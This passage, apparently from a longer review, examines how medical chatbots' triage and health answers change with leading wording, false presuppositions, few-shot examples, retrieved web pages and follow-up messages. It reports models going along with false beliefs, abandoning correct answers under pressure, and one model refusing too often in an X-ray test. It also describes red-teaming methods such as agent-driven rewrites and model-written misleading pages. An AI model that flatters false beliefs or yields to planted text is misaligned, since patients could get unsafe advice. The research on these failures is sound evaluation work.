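In cases with one correct answer, the remarks had no clear effect. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that, in the 14 cases that needed care within two days or sooner, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 17.9% of responses without an anchoring statement and 13.4% with one. The rate was lower with the statement, but the difference could be due to chance. In a published reply to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy explains that a remark can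 sway the recommendation when a case is ambiguous, but has less influence when the clinical signs are strong. This agrees with other tests' findings on borderline questions.

A relative's opinion may change some models' advice even in obvious emergencies. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues sent the released prompts for two clear emergencies to other models, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of each case. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of the diabetes case, and its advice varied most when the prompt contained an anchoring statement, such as a relative's opinion. These are small numbers from single cases.

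### The emergency figures in the same test

Most coverage concerned a different result. Advisory Board reported in *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) that ChatGPT Health underestimated the severity of emergencies more than half the time. That figure is correct for this test, in which ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to the emergency department, in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%). But the 64 responses covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses.

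The reasoning in the asthma replies has little to do with leading questions. ChatGPT Health identified the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of breathing trouble, then reassured the patient because they could still speak in full sentences. For less urgent cases, which patients could have monitored at home, it recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of responses.

These results depend on the form of the test. According to Pulse Today, a publication for British family doctors, an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed independent research but said the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. One of the journal's reviewers made a related objection and recommended letting the model answer freely. The reviewer also said that 960 responses amounted to less testing than it seems, because most of the variations hardly changed the output.

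Reassuring facts could also have a strong effect when they had no bearing on the patient's risk. One patient reported suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions of the message without test results, but in none of the 16 that included normal blood tests. But for another patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions with test results and only 7 of the 16 without. For most of the suicidal patients in the test, it never appeared.

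### How common false beliefs are in real questions

Framing or a friend's remark can make a question leading, but the question still has a sensible answer. Other questions assume something false, and two datasets give an idea of how common these are.

For *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected questions from "People Also Ask", Google's box of related questions. They searched for the 200 most prescribed drugs in the United States, picked a suggested question at random, then picked another from the new suggestions it opened, and continued for up to ten steps. Of the 4,012 different questions they gathered, 646 (16.1%) contained a false assumption. Another 302 (7.5%) implied a dangerous plan, such as taking a dog's supply of the sedative trazodone.

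False or dangerous questions also came in clusters. After one such question, the next was false or dangerous 32.8% of the time, against 21.2% after a sound one. The researchers conclude that misconceptions spread through a sequence of queries. Their software chose its path at random, so the clusters show which questions Google places close together, not how one person's thinking goes wrong. The clustering could still matter to a worried person who clicks on the questions in the box.

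Each question counts once toward the 16.1%, however many people ask it, so the figure is not the share of people who ask such questions. GPT-5 classified the questions after the researchers had adjusted its instructions to make its labels match human labels on a sample.

A lower figure comes from Reddit. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) searched 33,090 exchanges on a forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions, looking for cases in which the clinician corrected a false belief and answered a different question from the one the patient asked. They found 1,103, or 3.3%. This is a minimum, because they discarded exchanges that depended on missing context, and a doctor who checked 60 of the unselected exchanges found one that the search had missed. The two shares are hard to compare because writing out a medical history for a doctor is different from typing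 a few words about a drug. Neither dataset consists of messages to chatbots.

### How often models correct them

Published rates at which chatbots correct false assumptions range from below 30% to above 90%, and much of that difference comes from the choice of questions. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) contains 585 questions about cancer, each based on an assumption that experts confirmed was false. None of the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corrected more than 30% of them. Three cancer specialists had found the models' answers to ordinary questions from cancer patients generally accurate, so models that answer ordinary questions well can still fail to correct false assumptions.

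Xiong and colleagues got a very different result with the drug questions. They tested ten models on the questions that two classifiers had labelled the same way:

| Model | Dealt with the false presupposition | Dealt with the dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 92% |
| MedGemma 27B | 89% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 38% |
| Meditron 70B (medical) | 28% | 18% |

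GPT-4o, which was given both tests, handled 86% of the false presuppositions about drugs and at most 30% of those about cancer, so newer models can't explain the difference. *Cancer-Myth* describes its questions as adversarial, meaning they were designed to expose failures, and a mistaken belief in a detailed question about someone's cancer is probably harder to spot than the idea that metformin is banned. Results on such questions show that a weakness exists but don't measure how often patients encounter it.

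Some of the labels in the drug study are open to dispute. One question labelled "dangerous" is whether it is all right to take two 400 mg tablets of ibuprofen at once. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 replied that this is generally acceptable for a healthy adult, and the researchers criticise both because the total exceeds the usual dose without a prescription. Doctors do prescribe single doses of 800 mg, so the replies were more incomplete than wrong. GPT-4o failed more clearly when asked how to flush statins out of the body. It advised consulting a doctor, but then suggested a "natural liver cleanse" and a drink of lemon juice, olive oil and vinegar.

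That reply contains a warning but still helps with the plan. Sambara and colleagues set out to measure this pattern. They gave five models 100 of the Reddit questions and scored each reply twice, first on whether it corrected at least one false belief and then on whether it still supplied what the patient had asked for because of that belief.

| Model | Corrected a false belief | Went along with it anyway |
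|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

The two columns add up to far more than 100% for most models, so many replies did both. GPT-5 must have done both on at least 61 of the 100 questions. The paper's main example is a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin, has stubbed her toe, finds it red and asks how to get a splinter out. Diabetes makes foot infections dangerous, and the physicians on the team judged that someone needed to examine the toe at once. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, although she had already said it was, and then explained how to remove it.

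A physician reviewed ten GPT-5 replies that contained a correction. In three of them, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text, so a reader looking for instructions could easily miss it. Counting corrections alone would have given GPT-5 a score of 88% and missed most of these problems.

Failure to notice the mistake explains only part of the problem. In another run, Sambara and colleagues gave the models a list of the false beliefs, taken from the clinician's answer. Nearly every reply then contained a correction, but Claude Opus 4.5 still went along with the false belief in 33% of cases and GPT-5 in 60%. The researchers suspect that training has taught models that answering the question is helpful, even when a clinician would decline and talk about something else.

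The scoring seems fairly reliable. GPT-5 judged the replies, including its own, using conditions that physicians wrote for each question, and it matched two physicians' verdicts 93% of the time. Using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge gave much the same results. The standard for a good answer is strict, however. A reply that describes how to remove the splinter fails, even after clearly telling the patient to see a doctor first, but some clinicians might think it kinder to tell a patient who can't get an appointment how to do it as safely as possible. The dataset contains only cases in which a clinician chose to redirect the patient, so it doesn't show how often a second clinician would have answered the question as asked.

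The 100 questions also don't test for the opposite error, "correcting" a patient who is right, so Sambara and colleagues advise using them alongside ordinary questions. In their example of a false belief, a patient's smart ring showed a resting heart rate of 20 beats a minute. The clinician dismissed the reading as faulty because a patient with that heart rate would have been unresponsive. A model trained to distrust such premises would have been right about the ring, but it might also dismiss an alarming reading that was real.

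## Examples and other text placed before the question

Developers often put worked examples before a user's question to improve the answer. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, recommends two to five. Its sample prompt describes three patients, gives a diagnosis for each (pneumonia, meningitis and tuberculosis), then asks about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and protein in her urine. None of the three cases involves pregnancy, so they can do little to help the model recognise her illness. They mostly show it what an answer should look like, and may push it towards a particular answer.

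### What a model copies from examples

A language model continues the text it receives, so a series of questions with short answers makes another short answer more likely. In *SMMILE*, Rabow, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured this with 111 problems about medical images, for which 11 medical experts had written matching examples. Without examples, each of the 15 models reproduced the reference answer word for word in fewer than 4% of cases. Adding examples improved the form of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers much more than their medical content. Its word-for-word matches rose to 31.8%, while the share of its replies that clinicians judged correct in content rose from 21.6% to 32.4%.

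Examples also influence which answer the model chooses. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet photographs of skin lesions and asked whether each was malignant. When they raised the share of malignant examples while keeping the total number constant, all three models called more of the new lesions malignant, roughly in proportion. GPT-4o and Gemini showed a similar pattern when checking chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, but Claude declined to answer too often to give a usable result. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research on text which found that models also favour the answer that came last and answers that are common in their training data.

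It is sometimes sensible for a model to favor the answer that appears most often in its examples. If the examples are a fair sample of a clinic's patients, the share with cancer helps in judging how likely the next patient is to have it, just as a doctor expects more flu in winter. Three examples that a developer picked by hand don't show how common cancer is, but the model may respond to them in the same way.

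Examples can also affect predictions differently across groups of patients. When malignant examples were more common for one skin tone than another, the models' predictions for the two groups diverged by up to 30 percentage points. Making malignant examples equally common for both skin tones didn't fully solve the problem. Without examples, GPT-4o predicted cancer at almost the same rate for light and dark skin, but with balanced examples it predicted cancer about ten percentage points more often for dark skin.

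### One question with different examples

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Someone asks, "Does yoga improve the management of asthma?", and the correct answer is yes. Without examples, the model gives "yes" a score 0.8 higher than "no". When there are only two possible answers and the temperature is 1, the sampling formula reduces to

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*))

where *g* is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The model therefore says yes 69% of the time. Suppose that each example moves *g* by 0.4 towards its own answer, and that the last example counts double.

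A developer could use three example questions whose answer is no: whether antibiotics cure a cold, whether starving a fever works, and whether an ankle brace heals Achilles tendonitis. For a mixed set, the developer could keep two of these and add two whose answer is yes, such as whether vaccines prevent measles and whether sunscreen reduces sunburn.

| Answers in the examples, in order | *g* | Share of replies that say yes |
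|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.8 | 69% |
| No, no, no | −0.8 | 31% |
| No, yes, no, yes | 1.2 | 77% |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0.4 | 60% |

Every example is correct and none concerns yoga or asthma, yet the three "no" examples reverse the most common answer. With the mixed set, the most common answer stays yes, although the order of the examples still makes a difference of 17 points. A model that started out much surer (*g* = 4) would only go from 98% to 92% after the three "no" examples. In real models, the effects of examples don't add up this neatly, and their size varies between models.

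### Choice, answers, order and number

A tester can change which questions serve as examples, their answers, their order and their number, but it is hard to change one of these alone. Adding a fourth example to a set of three also changes the balance of answers and may change which answer comes last. *Delta-KNN* (2025), a study of Alzheimer's detection, shows the difficulty. Most ways of choosing a single example led to much worse results than using no example, probably because one example can show only one of the possible diagnoses. Performance peaked at four examples and then fluctuated.

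Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, separated the choice of examples from their order on general, non-medical tasks. They made ten sets of examples and put each set in ten different orders. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the accuracy with set *i* in order *j*, then

order sensitivity = average over *i* of the standard deviation of *a*ᵢ₁, …, *a*ᵢ₁₀

selection sensitivity = average over *j* of the standard deviation of *a*₁ⱼ, …, *a*₁₀ⱼ

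Rearranging the examples mattered almost as much as replacing them. Averaged over models and tasks, the standard deviation in scores was 2.0 percentage points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples themselves changed. For GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model in the test, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. With a standard deviation of two points, the best and worst of ten orders would typically be about six points apart. Developers can't simply look up a good order, because one that worked well for one set of maths problems was no better than a random order for another.

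More examples don't reliably help. *FewMMBench* (2026) reports that image-and-text models trained to follow instructions gained little from them. Eight examples were no better than four, and examples chosen for their similarity to the question were no better than random ones. Worked solutions can make models that reason at length before answering less accurate. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), one worked solution lowered accuracy on a hard maths exam by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) attributes part of the harm to length, because accuracy recovered when the researchers shortened the material before the question.

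Current models can still learn from examples. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra scored over 80% on a pattern puzzle after 32 examples, with its reasoning switched off. Together, these results suggest that examples help most when the model couldn't otherwise work out what the task is, which isn't the case with a question such as "Is this treatment effective?"

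Results on medical text are mixed too. *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes* found that examples made most general-purpose models worse. With three examples, Qwen2.5-72B gave an invalid answer 10.8% of the time, even though examples are supposed to show the answer format. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Identifying and Prioritizing Important Medical Jargons* found that examples made little difference when models picked out important terms from health records.

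### An early test with consumer health questions

The test closest to what a patient might ask is now mainly of historical interest. Fernández-Pichel, Losada and Pichel (2024), in *Large Language Models for Binary Health-Related Question Answering*, used yes/no questions from a research competition on health misinformation. They asked each question alone, after a sentence in which the user claims to be a non-expert looking for medical advice, and after a paragraph about a committee of leading experts reviewing the latest research. They also added up to three examples from the previous year's competition, about an ankle brace for Achilles tendonitis (no), yoga for asthma (yes) and starving a fever (no). The models ran at a temperature of zero and could answer only "yes" or "no".

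The table shows the share of correct answers in some conditions. The column headings are correct only if the researchers added the examples in the order they list them.

| Model | Text before the question | No examples | No | No, yes | No, yes, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | Non-expert | 48% | 64% | 74% | 76% |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert committee | 84% | 64% | 76% | 60% |
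| GPT-4 | Nothing | 86% | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | Non-expert | 86% | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | Expert committee | 88% | 88% | 92% | 90% |

GPT-3's 28-point gain from the three examples only offset the drop caused by the sentence about being a non-expert. The model had scored 76% when it received the question alone. With the three examples in place, its scores under the three prompts were 78%, 76% and 78%, so in this case the examples made it less sensitive to the other text.

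Under all three prompts, Llama 2 did better with two examples than with one or three. The set of two had one "yes" and one "no" and ended in "yes", whereas the sets of one and three had more "no" answers and ended in "no". This pattern is what we would expect if the model leaned towards the more common or the latest answer. But the number of examples, their balance and the last answer all changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Counting how often the model said "yes" in each condition would help.

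The test was also small. Every score is a multiple of two percentage points, which fits a set of 50 questions, so GPT-4's score changed by only one or two questions. The paper marks GPT-3's six-point gain under the expert prompt as significant but not its 28-point gain under the non-expert prompt, so the significance marks are not much help.

### Examples and answer position in a medical model

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, from March 2026, gives results for a newer model, Google's MedGemma, on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The smaller version, with 4 billion parameters, answered 47.6% correctly without examples and 35.7% with three. The loss of 11.9 points came with a strong preference for the first option:

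| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 32.2% | 25.1% | 21.4% | 21.3% |
| Chosen without examples | 45.9% | 22.1% | 17.8% | 14.2% |
| Chosen with three examples | 76.0% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% |

Someone who answered A every time would have scored 32.2%, so the examples left the model only 3.5 points better than that. The study measures the preference as position bias, the average gap between how often the model picks each letter and how often that letter is right:

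bias = ¼ Σᵢ |*P*(model picks *i*) − *P*(*i* is correct)|

It reports that the bias rose from 0.14 to 0.47. Applying this formula to the percentages in the table gives 0.07 and 0.22 instead, but the bias roughly tripled by either set of figures.

The cause is less certain, but the researchers suggest that the model picked up spurious patterns from the examples. They planned further tests with random examples, equal numbers of A, B, C and D answers, and the same examples in other orders, but the paper reports no results for these. Knowing the letters of the three correct answers would also help, because a set that ended in A could produce this effect by itself.

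When the prompt contained no examples, shuffling the answer options changed an average of 59.1% of the model's answers across four kinds of reordering. This figure should be treated with caution because the results are hard to reconcile with those of a separate test. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 27% under the three reorderings that moved the correct answer, where random guessing would score 25%. In the separate test, on 1,000 of the questions, the same model averaged 45.1% accuracy across four orders, and its answers agreed 70% of the time. A mistake in matching the shuffled letters to the right answers could explain the lower scores, but this can't be confirmed from the published figures.

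The 1,000-question test evaluated the first of two remedies, which was to ask each question with the options in four orders and take the majority answer. This raised accuracy to 49.0%, from an average of 45.1% for a single order. The practical gain may be small, because the model had already scored 47.6% on the full set of questions in their original order.

The other remedy is for the software to read the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and pick the highest, instead of letting the model write an answer. Accuracy rose to 51.8%, and position bias almost disappeared. The larger version of MedGemma scored 64.5% this way. The improvement is puzzling, because a model that writes a single letter at a temperature of zero should normally choose the most probable one anyway. Differences in the prompt or in how the software read the replies may explain part of it.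 Both remedies need a fixed list of options, so a developer could use them in a triage tool with four levels of urgency but not in an ordinary conversation.

### Order and irrelevant examples in questions with images

Rabow and colleagues also tested the order of the examples, using the 69 problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the real question. Accuracy rose by as much as 71 percentage points when they put such an example last and fell by as much as 47 points when they put it first. All nine models in this part of the study showed this pattern.

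The researchers describe the matching example as the most relevant one and conclude that relevant examples work best at the end. A simpler explanation is that the models often repeated the last answer in the prompt. A model that always did this would score 100% when the matching example came last, even if it ignored the image. In ordinary use, people don't know the answer in advance and can't arrange the examples to match it, so repeating the last answer would cause errors.

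To test the effect of faulty examples, Rabow and colleagues added one unrelated example to each problem. Average accuracy fell from 24.9% to 22.7% with a random example, and to 22.6% with one from the same medical specialty. The drop is about 9% in relative terms but only about two percentage points, and the uncertainty for each model was around four points. One model improved. Because the added examples were irrelevant rather than wrong, the test doesn't show what would happen if a developer's example contained a medical mistake.

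Even well-chosen examples did not always improve scores. GPT-4o's score, as judged by another model, rose from 32.6% to 49.9%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 37.2% to 36.2%. Seven of the 15 models did worse with examples than a program that picked one of the examples' answers at random.

### What is missing from the evidence on examples

Very little of this evidence concerns patients' questions. Three searches of arXiv and PubMed for work since 2025 found no test that varies the examples placed before consumer health questions and uses current chatbots. The 2024 study used patients' questions, but it changed only the number of examples, always drew them from the same three, and tested obsolete models. The newer studies cover exam questions, images and text classification. The last or most common answer in the examples probably influences today's models less, as seemed to be the case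 with GPT-4, but nobody appears to have measured this for health advice.

Users of a health app never see the examples its developer places before their question, so they can't tell whether a "no" about a treatment comes from the evidence or from three examples answered "no". Asking again wouldn't expose the problem, since the app would send the same examples each time. Those examples would bias answers for every user in the same way.

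### Web pages and retrieved documents

Few people write examples for a chatbot, but many chatbots search the web and add the results to the prompt. A retrieved page can work like an example because it shows the model an answer before the model gives its own. Unlike an example, the page also offers evidence, which a good chatbot should consider.

In an early test reported in *Dr ChatGPT tell me what I want to hear*, Koopman and Zuccon (2023) asked ChatGPT 100 yes/no questions about treatments, and it answered 80% correctly. Accuracy fell to 63% when they pasted in a web page that supported or opposed the treatment, even though they told ChatGPT to use its own knowledge as well. When the page reversed ChatGPT's answer, the new answer was wrong 68% of the time.

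The drop of 17 points probably overstates the harm. Only 35 of the questions had suitable pages, and all 35 came from the competition's 2021 set, which may have been harder. A ChatGPT model that Fernández-Pichel and colleagues tested without a page scored 68% on the 2021 questions and 76% on those from 2022. Koopman and Zuccon also conclude that even supporting evidence makes answers worse. By "supporting" they mean the page favours the treatment, so a supporting page is misleading if the treatment doesn't work.

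They also turned each question into its negative form, from "Can X treat Y?" to "X can't treat Y?", and accuracy fell to 56%. Some of the drop may come from English grammar. "No" in reply to "Vinegar can't treat an ear infection?" could mean that it can't, which is correct, but the scoring would count it as wrong.

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested the combined effect of a retrieved page and the user's stance in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about general health, each with web pages that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful. Some prompts also used misleading pages written by a language model. The user either asked neutrally or implied a belief. For instance, one user has heard that the drug Dupixent treats eczema but doesn't believe it, while another says a doctor recommended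 it and asks how it works. The table shows how often GPT-5's conclusion was correct on the general health questions.

| Page in the prompt | User's belief is true | Neutral question | User's belief is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 81.6% | 66.7% |
| Helpful | 96.9% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Harmful | 47.4% | 43.4% | 36.5% |
| Written by a model to mislead | 0.4% | 2.6% | 1.7% |

The page had far more influence than the user's stance. With no page, a user's false belief lowered accuracy by 15 points compared with the neutral question, but one helpful page removed that effect. A harmful page nearly halved the share of correct answers to neutral questions. With the most deceptive pages, which a model wrote from scratch to argue for the wrong answer, almost no answers were correct. The other five models showed a similar pattern.

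GPT-5 resisted harmful pages much better on COVID-19, still answering 80.2% of neutral questions correctly. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models harder against misinformation on that subject. If so, the protection doesn't extend to less prominent topics, such as using toothpaste on pimples.

The 175 harmful pages cover only 27 questions, and pages about the same question are likely to have similar effects, so the true uncertainty in the percentages is wider than the published intervals. If the developer has instructed the model to answer from the documents, a model that repeats them is working as intended, and the fault lies with whatever selected the page.

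When GPT-4.1 received only the most deceptive kind of web page, it was correct in 1.7% of cases, even when the user's belief was true. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% when the helpful page came first and 45.0% when it came second. The order of the pages made little difference, unlike the order of examples in the image test. This may be because an example ends with an answer in exactly the form the model has to produce, whereas the model has to interpret a web page.

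The researchers also let ranking software choose the ten best passages from all the pages. GPT-4.1 then answered only 13.0% of the neutral general health questions correctly. But the collection contained six misleading pages for every helpful one, and about 94% of the chosen passages came from the misleading pages. A real search would rarely return such a high share of misleading text. When eight of the ten passages were helpful, GPT-4.1 was nearly always right.

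### Misleading text after the first answer

Earlier messages are part of the prompt too, and a user may add new material after the chatbot has answered. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such additions in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, using 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model first answered normally and then received one follow-up message. Some messages only asked it to check its work, some reported that other people favoured a wrong option, and some contained a passage that made a wrong option look more plausible. The table gives the accuracy of the final answer for two of the five models.

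| Follow-up message | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Double-check because the stakes are high | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| Remove any unsupported assumptions | 69.6% | 91.8% |
| A senior clinician favours a wrong option | 54.0% | 92.0% |
| Misleading passage, offered as context to consider | 29.9% | 49.0% |
| Same passage, presented as relevant information found | 13.5% | 47.8% |

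The neutral requests serve as a control. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its answers in response to them, but Claude Sonnet 4 lost more than 21 points when the message only asked it to remove assumptions. Some of its losses in the other rows may therefore come from a general tendency to abandon an answer when someone questions it. That tendency can't explain the whole drop to 13.5%, which is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the passage must often have led it to a wrong option.

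GPT-4.1's answers changed in response to the passages but not to the senior clinician's opinion. This is partly reasonable, since an opinion without reasons is weak evidence and a medical argument is worth considering. Manczak and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the passages, with instructions to keep them medically accurate and not to contradict the correct answer. If some passages still changed the facts of the case, a change of answer would have been reasonable. Longer passages reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy more, which is consistent with the passages either misleading the model or changing the facts of the case.

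Misleading text in the first message caused much smaller losses than these, and the study concludes that models are especially vulnerable once a conversation is under way. Its figures only partly support this. The researchers tested the misleading passages only as follow-ups, so the effect of the same passages at the start is unknown. They tested suggestions of a wrong answer in both positions, but worded them differently. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 89.3% when the suggestions came in the first message and 48.6% when they came later, while GPT-4.1 averaged 92.1% and 89.5%. The timing may therefore have mattered a great deal for Claude Sonnet 4 and very little for GPT-4.1. Yun and colleagues' framing experiment also found larger effects in conversations, but there too the hints changed along with the number of messages.

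## Whether artificial tests and older models overstate the problem

Many of the most alarming figures about medical chatbots come from tests that look nothing like a patient's message. Some researchers keep changing a question until the model gets it wrong. Others use exam questions and make changes that patients never make, such as shuffling lettered options. Companies have also often replaced the tested models by the time a study appears. These objections are right about several of the best-known figures, but they don't show that wording hardly matters for people using a current chatbot at home.

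### How searching raises the failure rate

Suppose that each rewrite of a question has a 5% chance of flipping the answer, independently of the others. A tester who tries *n* rewrites will find at least one flip with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If each rewrite independently has a 5% chance of changing a model's answer, the chance that at least one does so is 5% for one rewrite, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. As with worst-case accuracy, the result gets worse as the tester adds versions, even though the model is no more sensitive.

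A patient who sends one message faces the 5% risk of a changed answer. If twenty patients each sent a different rewrite, one of them, on average, would get a changed answer. The 64% is useful to a developer who wants to know whether *any* of twenty descriptions of a heart attack leads to advice to stay at home, since one of millions of users may well write that description. It is a worst-case figure and a poor guide to the risk for one user asking one question.

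In practice, different rewrites tend to change the answers to the same questions, because answers to borderline questions change more easily. Suppose each of twenty rewrites changes the answers to 5% of questions. The worst-case figure, which counts every question whose answer changes under at least one rewrite, would be 5% if the rewrites all affected the same questions and 100% if each affected a different 5%. Researchers therefore need the results for each rewrite to work out a user's risk from a worst-case figure.

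### An automated search for failures

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, built a system that searches in this way. They call the method dynamic red-teaming: deliberately trying to make a model fail, and adapting each attempt to the model's earlier answers. For each of 16 models, they took 100 medical exam questions that the model had answered correctly. An AI agent then had up to five rounds to make the model answer each question wrongly. In each round, the agent chose one or more of six kinds of change to apply to the original question, stopping at the first wrong answer.

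The median failure rate was 94%. Even the most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69% of the questions. Repeated attempts explain part of this, since a model with an independent 21% chance of failing each round would fail 69% of the time over five rounds. But most of the other models failed within three rounds, so the changes themselves must have been hard to handle.

Several of them changed the correct answer. One replaced the right option with "None of the options are correct". Another asked which options were *not* the most likely cause, and the model had to list all of them to pass. DeepSeek-R1 failed one such question after naming three of the four. Used alone, this inversion caused failures in 60% of cases on average. Such a failure may expose poor logic, but it is not a flip caused by wording, because the question is different.

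Pan and colleagues themselves rate these changes as clinically implausible, but defend them as a way to tell whether a model understands the medicine or has memorised the exam, which is a reasonable aim. However, the 94% figure also includes more plausible changes. The researchers also told the models that more than one option could be correct, and this instruction alone cut three models' scores by over 35%. The agent's changes may have contributed little to some of those models' later failures.

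A second test used 192 open-ended health questions, with physicians' criteria for a good reply. The agent picked a criterion that the model's first reply had met, then rewrote the question once to try to make the model break it. Six leading models broke the chosen criterion in 76% of cases on average. Repeated attempts can't have inflated this figure, but the agent tailored each change to the reply it was trying to spoil. The researchers ran the attack three times on three models and got similar rates, so the attack works reliably. However, these repeat runs don't show how often a second reply to the unchanged question would have missed the same criterion.

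A third test, with 415 clinical scenarios, gives the figures closest to ordinary use. The agent made four kinds of change, and the researchers counted how often the model then gave a different recommendation.

| Change | Recommendations that changed |
|---|---|
| A sentence appealing to authority, habit, a recent case or similar | 81.1% |
| An emotional tone, such as anger or anxiety | 24.1% |
| The patient's identity, such as ethnicity or income | 24.0% |
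| Language or style, such as slang, limited English or Spanish | 23.9% |
| At least one of the four | 87% |

If the four effects were independent, about 92% of scenarios would have changed at least once. The actual figure is a little lower, which suggests that some scenarios were easier to change than others.

Even the 24% for emotional language is probably higher than a typical upset patient would cause. The agent could see the model's first answer and choose the emotion most likely to change it. Clinicians also wrote or selected the scenarios to bring out bias and deliberately left out detail, which may have made many of them close calls. But the researchers took the majority of five answers at a temperature of zero, so chance can't explain much of the 24%.

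### Chatter, everyday words and contradictions

In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) wrote 240 test cases rather than searching for failures. They gave seven models a tidy version and one altered version of each case, at a temperature of zero. The alterations fell into six groups of 40, including irrelevant chatter, everyday language, emotion and events told out of order.

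The tidy version of one case lists sudden chest pain, a scraped knee and hair loss, followed by a question about which is most urgent. In the altered version, the patient worries about going bald, mentions the chest pain in passing and asks to start with something to make their hair grow. Four large models each kept 37 of their 39 correct answers in this group, a loss of about 5%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, lost 8 of 38, or 21%.

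The models had more trouble when the patient's account contradicted the medical findings, as when someone denies drinking but has blood results typical of alcohol damage. Nine of GPT-5's 33 right answers became wrong, a flip rate of 27%. Shen and colleagues suggest that training may have made it too ready to agree with the user. But their flip rate leaves out wrong answers that became right, and the full results look different. All figures below are out of 40 cases.

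| Model | Everyday wording: right before, after | Contradiction: right before, after | Contradiction: right answers lost, gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39, 38 | 33, 29 | 9, 5 |
| DeepSeek | 39, 38 | 34, 38 | 2, 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39, 38 | 39, 35 | 4, 0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 39, 38 | 40, 34 | 6, 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38, 31 | 33, 26 | 9, 2 |

GPT-5 had a net loss of four answers, the same as Gemini 3 Pro and fewer than Qwen3-Max. DeepSeek did better with the contradictory accounts than with the tidy ones. GPT-5's answers were less stable, but the 27% figure makes its overall performance look worse than it was.

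The contradiction test also changed more than the wording. In one unaltered version, a patient claims to have well-controlled diabetes, and the text labels their blurred vision and itching as suspected complications. The altered version omits that label and has the patient ask whether these symptoms are "probably just age", so the model gets less information and an added cue. Patients do talk like this, so a chatbot should be able to handle it, but the result doesn't show that phrasing alone changed the answer.

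For chatter and emotion, Shen and colleagues measured how well the models extracted the relevant facts. They did not measure whether the advice changed. Their score is

(recall × purity) / log₁₀(tokens in the reply + 1)

where recall is the share of the expected facts that the model found, and purity is the share of its stated facts that were on the expected list. GPT-5's score fell by 2% with added chatter and by 39% with emotional language. With emotional language, DeepSeek's score rose by 25% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%.

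These percentages are hard to interpret. Under the published formula, even a perfect one-token reply would score only 3.3, yet some reported scores are above 6, so the researchers must have scaled them in a way they don't describe. In the published example for emotion, the frightened patient says "I can't breathe", but the tidy version doesn't mention breathlessness. The answer key includes this symptom, so a model could score higher on the emotional message simply because the message mentions it.

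Judged by what patients plausibly write, the changes in the two studies differ widely:

| Change | Same facts and question? | Would an ordinary patient do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking which options are *not* correct | No | No |
| Replacing the right option with "none" | No | No |
| Giving an impossible laboratory value | No | By accident, when copying a result |
| Adding a remark that echoes an answer option | Yes | Patients digress, but rarely so conveniently |
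| Reporting what most colleagues think | Adds a cue | Not in those words, but many pass on an opinion |
| Sounding angry or afraid, or using slang | Mostly | Yes |
| Adding chatter about television or a lost insurance card | Yes | Yes |
| Using everyday words and putting a minor complaint first | Mostly | Yes |
| Denying a problem that the symptoms suggest | No | Yes |
| Telling events out of order | Yes | Yes |

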